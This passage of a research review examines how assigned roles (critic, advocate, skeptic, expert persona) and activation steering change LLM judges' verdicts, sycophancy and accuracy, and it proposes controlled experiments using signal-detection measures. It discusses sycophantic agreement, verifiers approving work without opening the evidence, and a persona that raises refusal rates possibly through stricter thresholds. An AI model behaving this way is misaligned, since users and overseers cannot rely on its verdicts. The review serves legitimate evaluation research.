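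A model can leave its assigned role by becoming neutral or by taking the opposite role. In 150 runs in the charitable role, Claude produced 58 charitable, 35 neutral and 57 critical texts. Mistral Large produced 96, 33 and 15 in 144 runs, so it usually became neutral when it left the role. Dietrich considers reversal worse for a system like TRUST, because it leaves the system with two critics and no defender. Either departure may still lead to a more accurate verdict than defending a statement that the facts contradict.

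The comparison between Claude and Mistral is doubtful, however, because Mistral classified its own texts. Dietrich had originally chosen Mistral as the classifier because it was not one of the advocates. The study also doesn't compare Mistral's classifications with human ones, so readers can't tell whether a model left its role or Mistral misread the text.

### Whether the facts did it

The advocates gave the factual scores in the same replies as their reasoning. If a charitable advocate's reasoning led it to give a generous score, the table would show its role as fitting the facts. The average scores were similar, at about −0.2 for the charitable advocate and −0.3 for the critical one, but the two advocates were different models. Comparing one model's scores in both roles would show whether the role had already affected its reading of the facts.

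The models may also have dropped their roles partly because they were instructed to put the facts first. TRUST's original prompt included a rule that the fact-check always takes precedence, and only 10% of the charitable advocate's texts were charitable. The rate rose to 39% under a revised prompt with an instruction to look for a valid core even in a contradicted statement. Dietrich's description suggests that the revised prompt kept the precedence rule but placed it after the role instruction.

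The facts also don't explain every departure from the role. With the revised prompt, Claude kept the charitable role in about half of its runs on economic policy and contested research, but in only 18% of its runs on ideologically charged statements, such as one defending restrictions on press access to government briefings. A fact-check should settle less on questions of value, so Claude's own political leanings, rather than evidence, may have led it to drop the role in some of those runs.

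Changing the fact-checker gave the best test of the evidence's effect. On 30 German statements, Perplexity's sonar-pro found an average of 2.5 contradictions per statement, compared with 1.3 for Gemini. Claude reasoned charitably in 48% of runs with Gemini's reports and 33% with Perplexity's. This drop is significant by Dietrich's test (p = 0.007), but the test overstates the certainty because it treats five runs on the same statement as independent. On the English statements, Claude's rate rose from 39% to 45%, which could be chance, and neither of Mistral's two comparisons showed a significant change.

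Dietrich's results still count against full pre-emption, since advocates assigned opposite roles often took the same stance. They don't rule out a smaller role effect, like the one on investors' readings of company filings. They also come from one system, and there was no neutral control using the same models.

### When strictness corrects a lenient judge

Language models tend to agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is right, which researchers call sycophancy. A model reviewing work for someone who hopes it is finished may therefore be too lenient. Giving the model the role of critic could correct this by raising its threshold for accepting the work.

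In TeamBench, GPT-5.4 mini was a lenient Verifier, but it could tell good submissions from bad ones. If a critic's role raised its threshold to 0 and left d′ unchanged, its share of correct verdicts would rise from 71% to 86%.

Gemini 3 Flash could hardly tell correct programs from incorrect ones, so it would still get about 47% of verdicts wrong with the same threshold. A model that is already strict would probably do worse as a critic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was this strict on one collection, where it rejected more than half of the correct programs.

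A role could also improve d′ if sycophancy affects some claims more than others. Suppose users endorse half of the claims, regardless of whether they are true, and the model finds endorsed claims more convincing. The endorsements then make it harder for the model to tell true claims from false ones. A critic's role that made the model ignore the endorsements would raise d′. A role that only made the model stricter about every claim would correct its average leniency but leave it too harsh on claims that nobody had endorsed.

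A developer may be able to get the stricter threshold without assigning a role. The strict persona that Laddha and colleagues gave their judges included a rule to lower the score if uncertain, which might work just as well without the title of "highly critical academic reviewer". The wording that helped Ji's debating panel also gave the skeptic more precise rules about what to reject.

### Adding a skeptic to a model's activations

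Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, studied how critical roles affect sycophancy without putting the role in the prompt. Instead, they shifted the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces for every token, in a direction associated with a role.

They took the directions from a public library, whose makers had recorded a model's activations while it played each role and while it acted as its usual assistant. If r is the average for the role and a the average for the assistant, the role's direction is

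v = (r − a) / |r − a|

Dividing by the length of the difference makes every direction the same length. The researchers then replaced the activations h at one middle layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α controls the strength of the push. They chose α for each direction on separate questions, because too strong a push makes a model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

The test had 300 philosophical questions. In each, a user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched it. Kelkar and colleagues measured

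s = ln P(answer that matches the user) − ln P(other answer)

so a fall in s means less agreement. For comparison, they built a direction specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The unmodified models agreed with the user 59.7% of the time for Gemma 2 27B and 84% for Qwen 3 32B. The table shows how each direction changed s and, in brackets, the rate of agreement in percentage points.

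| Direction | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

The skeptic direction halved Gemma's odds of agreeing with the user and changed its rate of agreement about as much as the purpose-built direction did. On Qwen, the judge direction lowered s almost as much as the skeptic direction did but changed few answers, presumably because Qwen had strongly favoured the user's answer to begin with.

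On Qwen, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Random directions also reduced s, and their effects varied so much that the three role directions were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations from the random average. On Gemma, where random directions had little effect, the gap was 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations.

A role's name did not reliably indicate its effect. Agreement fell when the researchers pushed Gemma towards "scientist" or "contrarian", but on Qwen it fell when they pushed away from those roles. Pushing Gemma towards "peacekeeper", "pacifist" and "collaborator" had little effect.

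### Sixteen claims are a small check

A model that contradicted everyone would also score well on this test, so less agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, especially on philosophical questions with no agreed answer. Kelkar and colleagues therefore gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. With the skeptic or judge direction, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did with no direction. With the devil's advocate direction, it did so 13 times, and the other three replies were unclear.

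The eight true claims matter most, because an overly critical model would reject some of them. But a model that wrongly rejected 30% of true claims would still accept all eight about 6% of the time. The claims were also easy (one of the false ones was that water is a chemical element), and a direction could leave the model's judgement of such claims unchanged while making it reject true claims that are harder to judge. The check also could not have shown an improvement, since the unmodified model already scored 16 out of 16.

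The grading adds further doubt because a single AI reviewer graded the replies, knowing which direction had produced each one. It credited any reply that showed the correct fact, even if the reply also misleadingly agreed with the user. Of the 144 saved excerpts across all conditions, 99 had reached the 500-character storage limit, so the reviewer could not see how those replies ended.

Both tests also changed the activations directly, and telling the model "you are a skeptic" in a prompt might not have the same effect. The skeptic direction sometimes affected only style. On one philosophical question, Gemma wrote that it "must respectfully disagree" with the user but chose the same answer as before.

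*SWAY* (2026) tested a prompt that encourages the model to consider both a claim and its opposite before answering. The prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in most of the models and datasets, though Claude Haiku overcorrected on some questions and leaned against the user's framing. In another test, Claude Sonnet still responded to explicit evidence for and against a claim. Adding a similar test to the 16 claims would be useful because a method that reduces agreement could also make a model less likely to change its answer for good reasons, a risk that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns about.

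### Devil's advocates in groups of models

An earlier study, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a dissenter could protect a model from a mistaken majority. It adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else give it. The researchers took questions a model had answered correctly and asked them again after showing it the same wrong answer from up to nine other participants. Llama-3-8B gave up more of its correct answers as the number of participants grew, and it conformed most in subjects where it was least accurate.

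Zhu and colleagues also added a devil's advocate, an extra participant who gave a different wrong answer. Gemma2 and Llama-3 then kept more of their correct answers. Mistral and Qwen2 improved less, but they had already resisted the majority better.

The tested model never had the role of devil's advocate, so the experiment can't show that having it improves a model's judgement. The extra answer also changed the information in the prompt. Agreement among five people is weaker evidence when a sixth disagrees, so a sensible reader would trust the majority somewhat less.

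However, some of the conformity was probably a reaction to repetition. Replacing the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that everyone had chosen B also reduced conformity, even though the sentence contains the same information. These models had at most nine billion parameters and are now old.

Later work suggests that the quality of the dissent matters. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that one correct dissenter can make models much less likely to give in to a group, but that adversarial members can lower a group's accuracy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) varied how agreeable the debaters and judges were, and found that sycophancy ended disagreements before the group had reached the right answer and made debates less accurate than a single model. A critic may help such a group if its objections are sound, but a critic that objects to everything doesn't help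 the others tell which objections to accept.

### Sincere and assigned dissent among people

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes a psychology experiment that compared sincere disagreement with role-played disagreement. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case, and each learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high award, either as her real opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical, so only the apparent sincerity differed.

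*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports an earlier comparison in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to reinforce their original view. The paper's own study measured the number and quality of solutions people produced after hearing either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to match the assigned position, or known to contradict it. The sincere dissenter was more effective than all three kinds of advocate, including the one known to believe the assigned position.

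A critic's sincerity may affect the quality of its arguments as well as how the audience responds. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people assigned to be devil's advocates can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, which makes their objections superficial. It also cites an experiment in which a language model acted as devil's advocate for groups of people making risk predictions and improved their decisions under some conditions.

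These studies measured how dissent affects the people who hear it, not whether playing devil's advocate makes someone a worse judge. They are most relevant to systems that pass a critic's objections to another model or to a person. A recipient who is told that the objections come from an assigned critic might find them less persuasive, even if they are right.

### Expert roles and factual accuracy

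Recent controlled tests give little evidence that telling a model "you are an expert reviewer" makes it more knowledgeable as well as more careful. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) wrote twelve personas, including a critic and experts in several fields, and tested small models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The table shows accuracy without a persona, average accuracy across all twelve personas, and accuracy with the expert persona that matched the subject.

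| Model | No persona | Average persona | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Matching the expert to the subject didn't reliably help, so much of the harm seems to come from adding any persona. In a separate comparison of persona lengths, the shortest version lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

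The largest losses may have occurred because the persona changed the form of the answers and the scoring program misread them. With a matching expert persona, Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Llama probably hadn't just become worse at recalling social science. Llama also lost 4.4 points overall when the researchers only replaced its default system prompt with an empty one.

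Personas did help with other tasks. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for one collection of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. This could be another threshold shift. Testing the persona on harmless requests would show whether the model also refused more of those.

*Scientific Agents* (2026) found a much smaller effect with detailed professional profiles on nine scientific benchmarks. A profile matching the benchmark's field changed average accuracy by −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.5 to +0.2). It did no better than a one-sentence persona, a general guide to rigour or a profile from an unrelated field. The matching profile changed accuracy by −1.3 points (interval −4.8 to +2.3) on detecting errors in laboratory protocols, the task closest to a critic's work. A modest benefit or harm on that task is therefore still possible.

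Roles seem to help more in open-ended work. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks that real users had given to a model along with a role, and ran them on eight models with and without that role. A language model graded the replies against checklists. The role raised scores for factual correctness in seven of the eight models, by up to 9 points, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by nearly 5. Scores for expert depth rose by as much as 20 points. A grader may give an answer credit for sounding expert, so the gain in correctness is less certain than one measured against an answer key.

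The roles also made all eight models worse at following explicit instructions, by 17 to 30 points. This result is firmer because a program checked whether the models followed the instructions, which included word counts and forbidden words. In one example, a model asked to write a guideline on heart failure without commas did so when it had no role, but used commas and cited an invented reference when given the role of a cardiologist. Ji and colleagues tested mainly rules of format and wording, so the loss may not extend to rules about evidence. If it does, a verifier with an expert title could be more likely to ignore an instruction to use only the sources supplied.

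## Tests that separate the role's effect from the evidence's

In a role swap, a researcher changes the model's role while keeping the evidence identical. She can learn whether a critic rejects more claims than the neutral control does, but not whether the critic still responds to the evidence. She can test that with an evidence swap, which changes or removes the evidence while the role stays the same. If the critic ignores the evidence, though, the role may not be the cause, because the same model might ignore it without the role. Using both swaps on the same claims distinguishes most of the possible mechanisms.

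### Claims with known answers

One test could use 500 claims about invented clinical trials, such as that a drug halved deaths, with three versions of the evidence for each. In the supporting version, a table gives death rates of 10% without the drug and 5% with it. In the contradicting version, both rates are 10%. In the version with missing evidence, a table of the same size gives the patients' ages but no death rates. The model must classify the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or insufficient. The first answer counts as accepting the claim, and the other two count as rejecting it.

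Because the trials are fictional, the researcher knows the right answers and the model can't recall the results from its training. When the evidence is missing, a critic that answers "contradicts" has invented a contradiction, and an advocate that answers "supports" has accepted a claim without evidence. These errors would not show up in the other two versions.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, created a similar condition with 300 real claims from fact-checking organizations. They normally gave each model the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. When they kept only the unrelated passages, their systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a model's training data can include the truth about a well-known claim.

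Tests on real work also need human labels, which are less certain. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers judged whether agents' spreadsheets and slides met 2,464 criteria. They disagreed on about 8% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Wrong labels can't create a difference in verdicts between two roles, but they make every judge look less sensitive than it is.

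### Separating the role from its instructions

Published role prompts usually contain instructions as well as the role's name. Dietrich's charitable advocate, for example, was told to score more generously in borderline cases and when in doubt. Comparing that prompt with a neutral one can't show whether the name had any effect.

Testing every role with every instruction can separate the effect of a role's name from the effect of an explicit rule. The prompt could give no role, or it could say "You are a critic", "You are an advocate" or "You are a gardener". The instruction could ask the model to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, either with nothing added or followed by "If in doubt, reject" or "If in doubt, accept". This makes twelve prompts. Comparing roles under the plain instruction gives the effect of the name alone, and comparing instructions without a role gives the effect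 of the rule.

The gardener is a placebo, a role of about the same length that implies no particular way of treating claims. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also included placebo labels when it tested how labels affect a judge's rankings. Placebos matter because irrelevant text can change verdicts. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study, an unrelated earlier exchange raised the rate of false rejections by 1.6 percentage points in one of the three models. If a critic rejects more claims than the control but no more than a gardener does, the critic role has no effect beyond that of an irrelevant role.

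The explicit rules also show whether prompting can move a model's threshold at all. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models because even the strongest strict and lenient instructions hardly changed their verdicts. A role that has no effect on such a model might still affect others. But excluding unresponsive models means that the results describe only responsive ones. In one of the excluded models, the earlier audit and repair raised false rejections by 1.6 points instead of lowering them.

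### Repeats of the same prompt

If a model accepts a claim with probability q, two runs of the same prompt will give different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% when q is 0.9. The experiment should therefore run every prompt several times and compare how often the verdict changes between roles with how often it changes between repeats of the same prompt.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran each prompt eight times with some randomness in the output. Without randomness, a claim that the control would accept 90% of the time and the critic 70% of the time would probably count as accepted by both, which would hide the role effect. They also worded the request five ways, and several comparisons were significant with some wordings but not others.

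Repeats are also the right comparison for systems that combine several roles, because such systems make more calls to the model. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a panel in which an advocate and a challenger proposed findings and an auditor checked them. A single judge with nine billion parameters was right on 186 of the 300 claims. Replacing its verdict with the panel's whenever the panel reached one raised this to 195. Running the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised it to 196 with a similar amount of computation. The roles therefore gave no measurable improvement over repetition.

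### Verdicts, reasons and confidence

The model should give its verdict first in half of the runs and its reasons first in the other half. If the critic separates supported claims from contradicted ones only when it gives reasons first, the role hasn't fixed its verdict, and the model needs to write out its reasoning before judging. If it rejects both kinds of claim in either order, the role more likely fixed the verdict in advance (pre-emption). This comparison requires turning off any reasoning the model does before it replies.

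Reasoning may improve a judge without removing the influence of its prompt. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri turned reasoning on, false rejections fell from 18.5% to 6.3% in one model and from 23.2% to 5.9% in another. The earlier audit and repair lowered these rates further, by about the same proportion as they had without reasoning.

The model should also rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that the evidence supports the claim. The researcher can then apply different cutoffs to the ratings. To compare critic A from the earlier example with the control, she lowers the critic's cutoff until the critic accepts 20% of the contradicted claims, as the control does. If it now accepts about 80% of the supported claims, it can distinguish supported from contradicted claims as well as the control can.

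Ratings can also show partial pre-emption. Suppose the critic from the earlier example, which rejects a random quarter of claims and otherwise judges like the control, is confident in those rejections. At a cutoff where the control accepts 95% of supported claims and 48% of contradicted ones, this critic accepts only 71% and 36%. A critic that was only stricter could match the control's rates at a low enough cutoff, but this one can't accept more than 75% of supported claims until it also accepts ones it confidently rejected.

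*LLMs as Signal Detectors* cautions that a curve built from confidence levels is a substitute for one built by changing the threshold directly. The explicit rules do change the threshold, so the researcher can check whether the two methods agree.

A critic may also tend to answer "no" regardless of the question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tested for this by asking whether using a tool was a wise choice and then, in reversed wordings, whether it was a mistake. A tendency to answer "no" makes a model look less favorable to tool use under the original question and more favorable under the reversed one. If the model's real threshold for approving tool use is τ and this tendency shifts it by b, the two measured thresholds are τ + b and τ − b. Their average is τ, and half their difference is b.

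For four of the 16 models in that test, the apparent reluctance to act came mainly from a bias toward answering "no". For the other twelve, the reluctance remained after correcting for that bias. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tested judges with paired wordings and found that a judge can answer "yes" to both a question and its opposite. In the trial experiment, the researcher could ask both whether the evidence supports the claim and whether it fails to support it.

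### A worked comparison

Suppose the experiment gives these invented results. The first two judges are the neutral control and critic A from the earlier example.

| Judge | Accepted, supporting evidence | Accepted, contradicting evidence | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 1.68 | 0 |
| Strict critic | 60% | 8% | 52 points | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Pre-empted critic | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 0.12 | 1.34 |

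The strict critic's gap is eight points smaller than the control's, but its sensitivity is almost the same. For a given d′, the gap shrinks as the threshold moves in either direction from the midpoint between the two kinds of claim. With the control's d′ of 1.68, raising the threshold c to 0.58 should reduce the gap to about 53 points, close to the strict critic's.

An extremely strict judge could have a small gap without any loss of sensitivity. If the control raised its threshold until it accepted only 10% of supported claims, it would accept about 0.15% of contradicted ones, and its gap would be about 10 points. The pre-empted critic also accepts 10% of supported claims, but it accepts 8% of contradicted ones, more than 50 times the rate expected from strictness alone, so changing its threshold can't restore the lost sensitivity.

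In the control, the same model separates the claims well without the role, so the 2-point gap can't be due to an inability to understand the tables. The role could still make the model read them badly rather than settle its verdict in advance. Testing the critic with stronger evidence, such as a contradicting table that shows deaths doubled, would help distinguish these explanations. Its performance should improve if it was reading the tables badly, but not if its verdict was fully settled in advance.

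Even that comparison needs the control, because models can be insensitive to the strength of evidence when they have no special role. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, models responded to whether an action would help or harm, but no model was reliably more likely to accept the most helpful actions than slightly helpful ones.

### How many claims the experiment needs

Testing both roles on the same claims reduces the number needed, because only the claims whose verdicts change carry information about the role effect. Let p be the share of verdicts that change and δ the net change in acceptance. If the critic turns 10% of verdicts from acceptance to rejection and 5% from rejection to acceptance, p is 15% and δ is 5 points. The number of claims needed is approximately

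n ≈ [1.96√p + 0.84√(p − δ²)]² / δ²

with p and δ written as fractions. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here √0.15 is 0.387 and √0.1475 is 0.384, so the bracket is 1.082 and n is 1.170/0.0025, or about 470.

| Net change in acceptance | 15% of verdicts change | 30% of verdicts change |
|---|---|---|
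| 10 points | 120 claims | 230 claims |
| 5 points | 470 claims | 940 claims |
| 2 points | 2,900 claims | 5,900 claims |

If each role judged different claims, the researcher would need about 1,100 claims per role to detect a fall in acceptance from 80% to 75%. Repeated runs reduce p by averaging out chance changes, but they don't add claims, so eight runs on 60 claims are not equivalent to one run on 480. The researcher should also report the changes in each direction, because δ alone doesn't show how many there were. Brown and colleagues similarly recommend testing judges for both harmful and helpful changes, across several tasks, models and wordings.

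These numbers are enough to detect a role effect but may not be enough to show that sensitivity is unchanged. With 500 claims, and treating all verdicts as independent, the difference in d′ between the strict critic and the control is −0.02, with a 95% interval of about −0.29 to +0.24. The lower end corresponds to a fall in the control's accuracy from 80% to about 76%. Ruling out a loss of that size requires more claims.

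The claims should also be moderately difficult, because d′ is unstable when a judge accepts almost nothing or almost everything. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure from users, illustrates this with GPT-6 Luna under three system prompts. With neutral messages, hit rates were only 3% to 6% and false-alarm rates about 0% to 1%. The d′ values were 0.86, 1.21 and 0.62, but their 95% intervals all overlapped, and the interval for 0.62 ran from 0.09 to 1.30.

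### What each mechanism predicts

Chen and colleagues set out competing predictions for their study of how an assistant's checks are described. A convincing description could lower d′ by making errors harder to catch, or it could move the threshold by making the reader more doubtful. The table gives competing predictions for roles.

| Mechanism | Supporting and contradicting evidence | Missing evidence | Further check |
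|---|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | Both acceptance rates move in the same direction, and d′ barely changes | Acceptance moves in that direction too | A different cutoff on the confidence ratings removes the role effect |
| Changed reading of the evidence | The role effect depends on the kind of evidence | Little change | Confidence ranks the claims in a different order |
| Invented faults | Acceptance falls by a similar proportion for both | More answers of "contradicts" | The model cites faults that the evidence doesn't contain |
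| Approval without checking | Acceptance is high for both | Acceptance is nearly as high | The log shows that the model never opened the evidence |
| Pre-emption | Acceptance is nearly equal, low for a critic and high for an advocate | The same verdict again | The neutral control separates the same claims |
| Poor understanding, whatever the role | Acceptance is nearly equal | Similar acceptance again | The neutral control fails as well |

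A role could cause several of these at once. For instance, an advocate's role that stops a model from opening a file would cause both pre-emption and approval without checking. The log check works only if the model has to fetch the evidence. When the evidence is already in the prompt, no log records whether the model used it, so the evidence swap is the main test.

### Sorting claims by prior belief

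A model may have learned in training that a real claim is true or false, a problem that invented trials avoid. If a critic rejects a real claim whatever the evidence is, the cause may be its training rather than its role.

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first ask the model about each claim several times without evidence. They sort the claims by whether the model is right and whether it gives the same verdict every time. They then show the model misleading evidence for claims it had right and accurate evidence for claims it had wrong. GPT-4o wrote the misleading versions by replacing names and other details or by contradicting the original evidence more broadly.

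The persistence rate is the share of correct verdicts that a model keeps after seeing misleading evidence, and the correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that it corrects after seeing accurate evidence. The table gives both rates for five of the seven models, split by whether the model's verdicts without evidence were consistent.

| Model | Persistence, consistent | Persistence, inconsistent | Correction, consistent | Correction, inconsistent |
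|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 48.5% | 43.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 60.8% | 29.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 25.3% | 24.7% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.0% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% |

In all seven models, accurate evidence corrected more of the inconsistent errors than of the consistent ones, although the difference in Mistral-7B was under one point. Consistent errors can therefore look like pre-emption even when the model has not been given a role.

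Sun and colleagues combine the two rates into a margin:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A judge that never changes its verdict has a margin of 0, because it keeps every right verdict and corrects no wrong ones. A judge that always adopts the evidence's conclusion also has a margin of 0. DeepSeek-V3's margin was 0.12 on claims where it was consistent and 0.11 on the others. The published figure of 0.235 is the sum of the two. Llama-3-8B's margins were −0.39 and −0.27, so misleading evidence changed its right verdicts more often than accurate evidence changed its wrong ones.

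For a test of roles, the sorting is more useful than the margin. A verifier that must use only the supplied evidence should follow it even when it is false, but the margin penalizes this. A researcher could sort the claims by the neutral control's beliefs and compare the roles within each group. If the claims were sorted by each role's own beliefs, the groups would contain different claims for each role, which might explain a difference in verdicts.

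She could also run the critic without evidence. If it calls more claims false than the control does, the role has given it an initial leaning. She can then use the evidence swap to test whether evidence can overcome that leaning. Sun and colleagues did not vary the role, and most of their models are old.

### Reversing the evidence

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested five models on scientific claims about COVID-19 and on rumours reported in the news. The models frequently reversed their verdicts when the stance of the evidence changed. They also struggled to give stable verdicts when two documents conflicted, and the order of the documents affected the result.

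Frequent reversals count against full pre-emption, but they don't show that a model weighs evidence well, because a model that copied each document's stated conclusion would also reverse its verdict every time. In the thesis's separate tests on health questions, documents written to mislead could reduce agreement with the correct answers almost to zero.

The trial experiment can also test whether the model simply copies a document's stated conclusion. In some versions, a sentence could claim that the drug halved deaths while the table below it shows equal death rates. A model that accepts the claim has responded to a change in the document without evaluating the data. Other versions could reword the supporting document without altering its figures, as a control for irrelevant changes, and the verdict should stay the same.

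A verdict can also stay the same when the evidence has an effect, because a strict critic may reject both versions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* addresses this problem by comparing how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" across paired questions. One pair asks whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that ignores the room's condition has the same preference in both cases. A model that takes the condition into account but is too ready to act may answer "yes" to both, but it still prefers "yes" more strongly for the dry room.

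A model in the role of a strict critic might give "supports" a probability of 0.40 for the supporting table and 0.02 for the contradicting one. It would reject the claim in both cases, but the evidence clearly affects its judgement. Probabilities of 0.03 for both tables would suggest pre-emption. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers could use its confidence ratings or the share of repeated runs in which it accepts the claim.

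### Scoring constant verdicts

A judge that always gives the same verdict can score well on an unbalanced test. In the collection of bankers' judgements, 66.3% of the criteria were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate. Dücker and colleagues therefore use the F1 score for unmet criteria, which would be zero for this judge because it finds none of them.

This score penalizes a judge that approves everything, but a critic that always answers "unmet" would still get an F1 of about 0.50 (2 × 0.337 / 1.337). It would find every unmet criterion, and 33.7% of its answers would be right.

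Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, use a measure that gives zero in both cases:

score = (% of correct work accepted) + (% of incorrect work rejected) − 100

This score equals the raw gap in the worked comparison, because the share rejected is 100 minus the share accepted. The control scores 80 + 80 − 100 = 60, the strict critic 60 + 92 − 100 = 52, and the pre-empted critic 10 + 92 − 100 = 2. The score therefore detects constant verdicts, but it also falls when only the threshold moves, so the researcher still needs d′ or a full curve.

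A verifier's average acceptance rate can hide the fact that it gives every solution to some tasks the same verdict. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write programs that check agents' work, one for each of 222 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's programs had the highest score, 62.1, and accepted 67.4% of correct solutions on average. In the records of nine models that the researchers analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that each program was somewhat too strict. In a separate run, one Astra program rejected all nine correct solutions to a banking task because its list of permitted actions omitted a harmless lookup.

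These verifiers were programs, not models in a role, but the lesson applies to both. A critic that accepts 60% of supported claims might be moderately strict on all subjects or reject every claim on certain ones. The researcher should report results by subject and the share of claims that received the same verdict with all three versions of the evidence.

### Controls missing from the published studies

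Most of the main experiments have at least one of three important features of this design: a control with the same model and no role, matched versions of the evidence or work, and errors reported for both good and bad cases. The table shows which experiments have each feature.

| Study | Same model without a role | Matched versions | Both error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues, judges with personas | Yes | No | No |
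| Li and colleagues, diagnoses with known answers | Yes | No | No |
| Asaad and colleagues, company filings | No, the comparison prompt also assigned a role | No | No |
| Ji, panel of skeptic, advocate and expert | No, the single judge was another model | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, software teams | No | No | Yes |
| Jin and Chen, code review | No | Yes, a correct and a buggy program for each task | Yes |
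| Jeffries, archive searches | No | Yes, with and without the missing fact | No, every answer was false |

No study has all three. Some studies removed the role and others swapped the evidence or the work, but none did both. Pre-emption by a role is the least tested of the mechanisms because detecting it requires both changes at once.

Other controls are also rare. Neither Li and colleagues nor Asaad and colleagues report repeating identical prompts. *Scientific Agents* included a profile from an unrelated field, but it measured performance on scientific benchmarks, not how verdicts change when the evidence changes.

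A test with four role lines, three versions of the evidence and 500 claims needs 6,000 prompts under the plain instruction. Running each prompt eight times gives 48,000 verdicts per model. Laddha and colleagues collected 64,824 verdicts for each persona they tested, so the number of verdicts required doesn't explain the gap.
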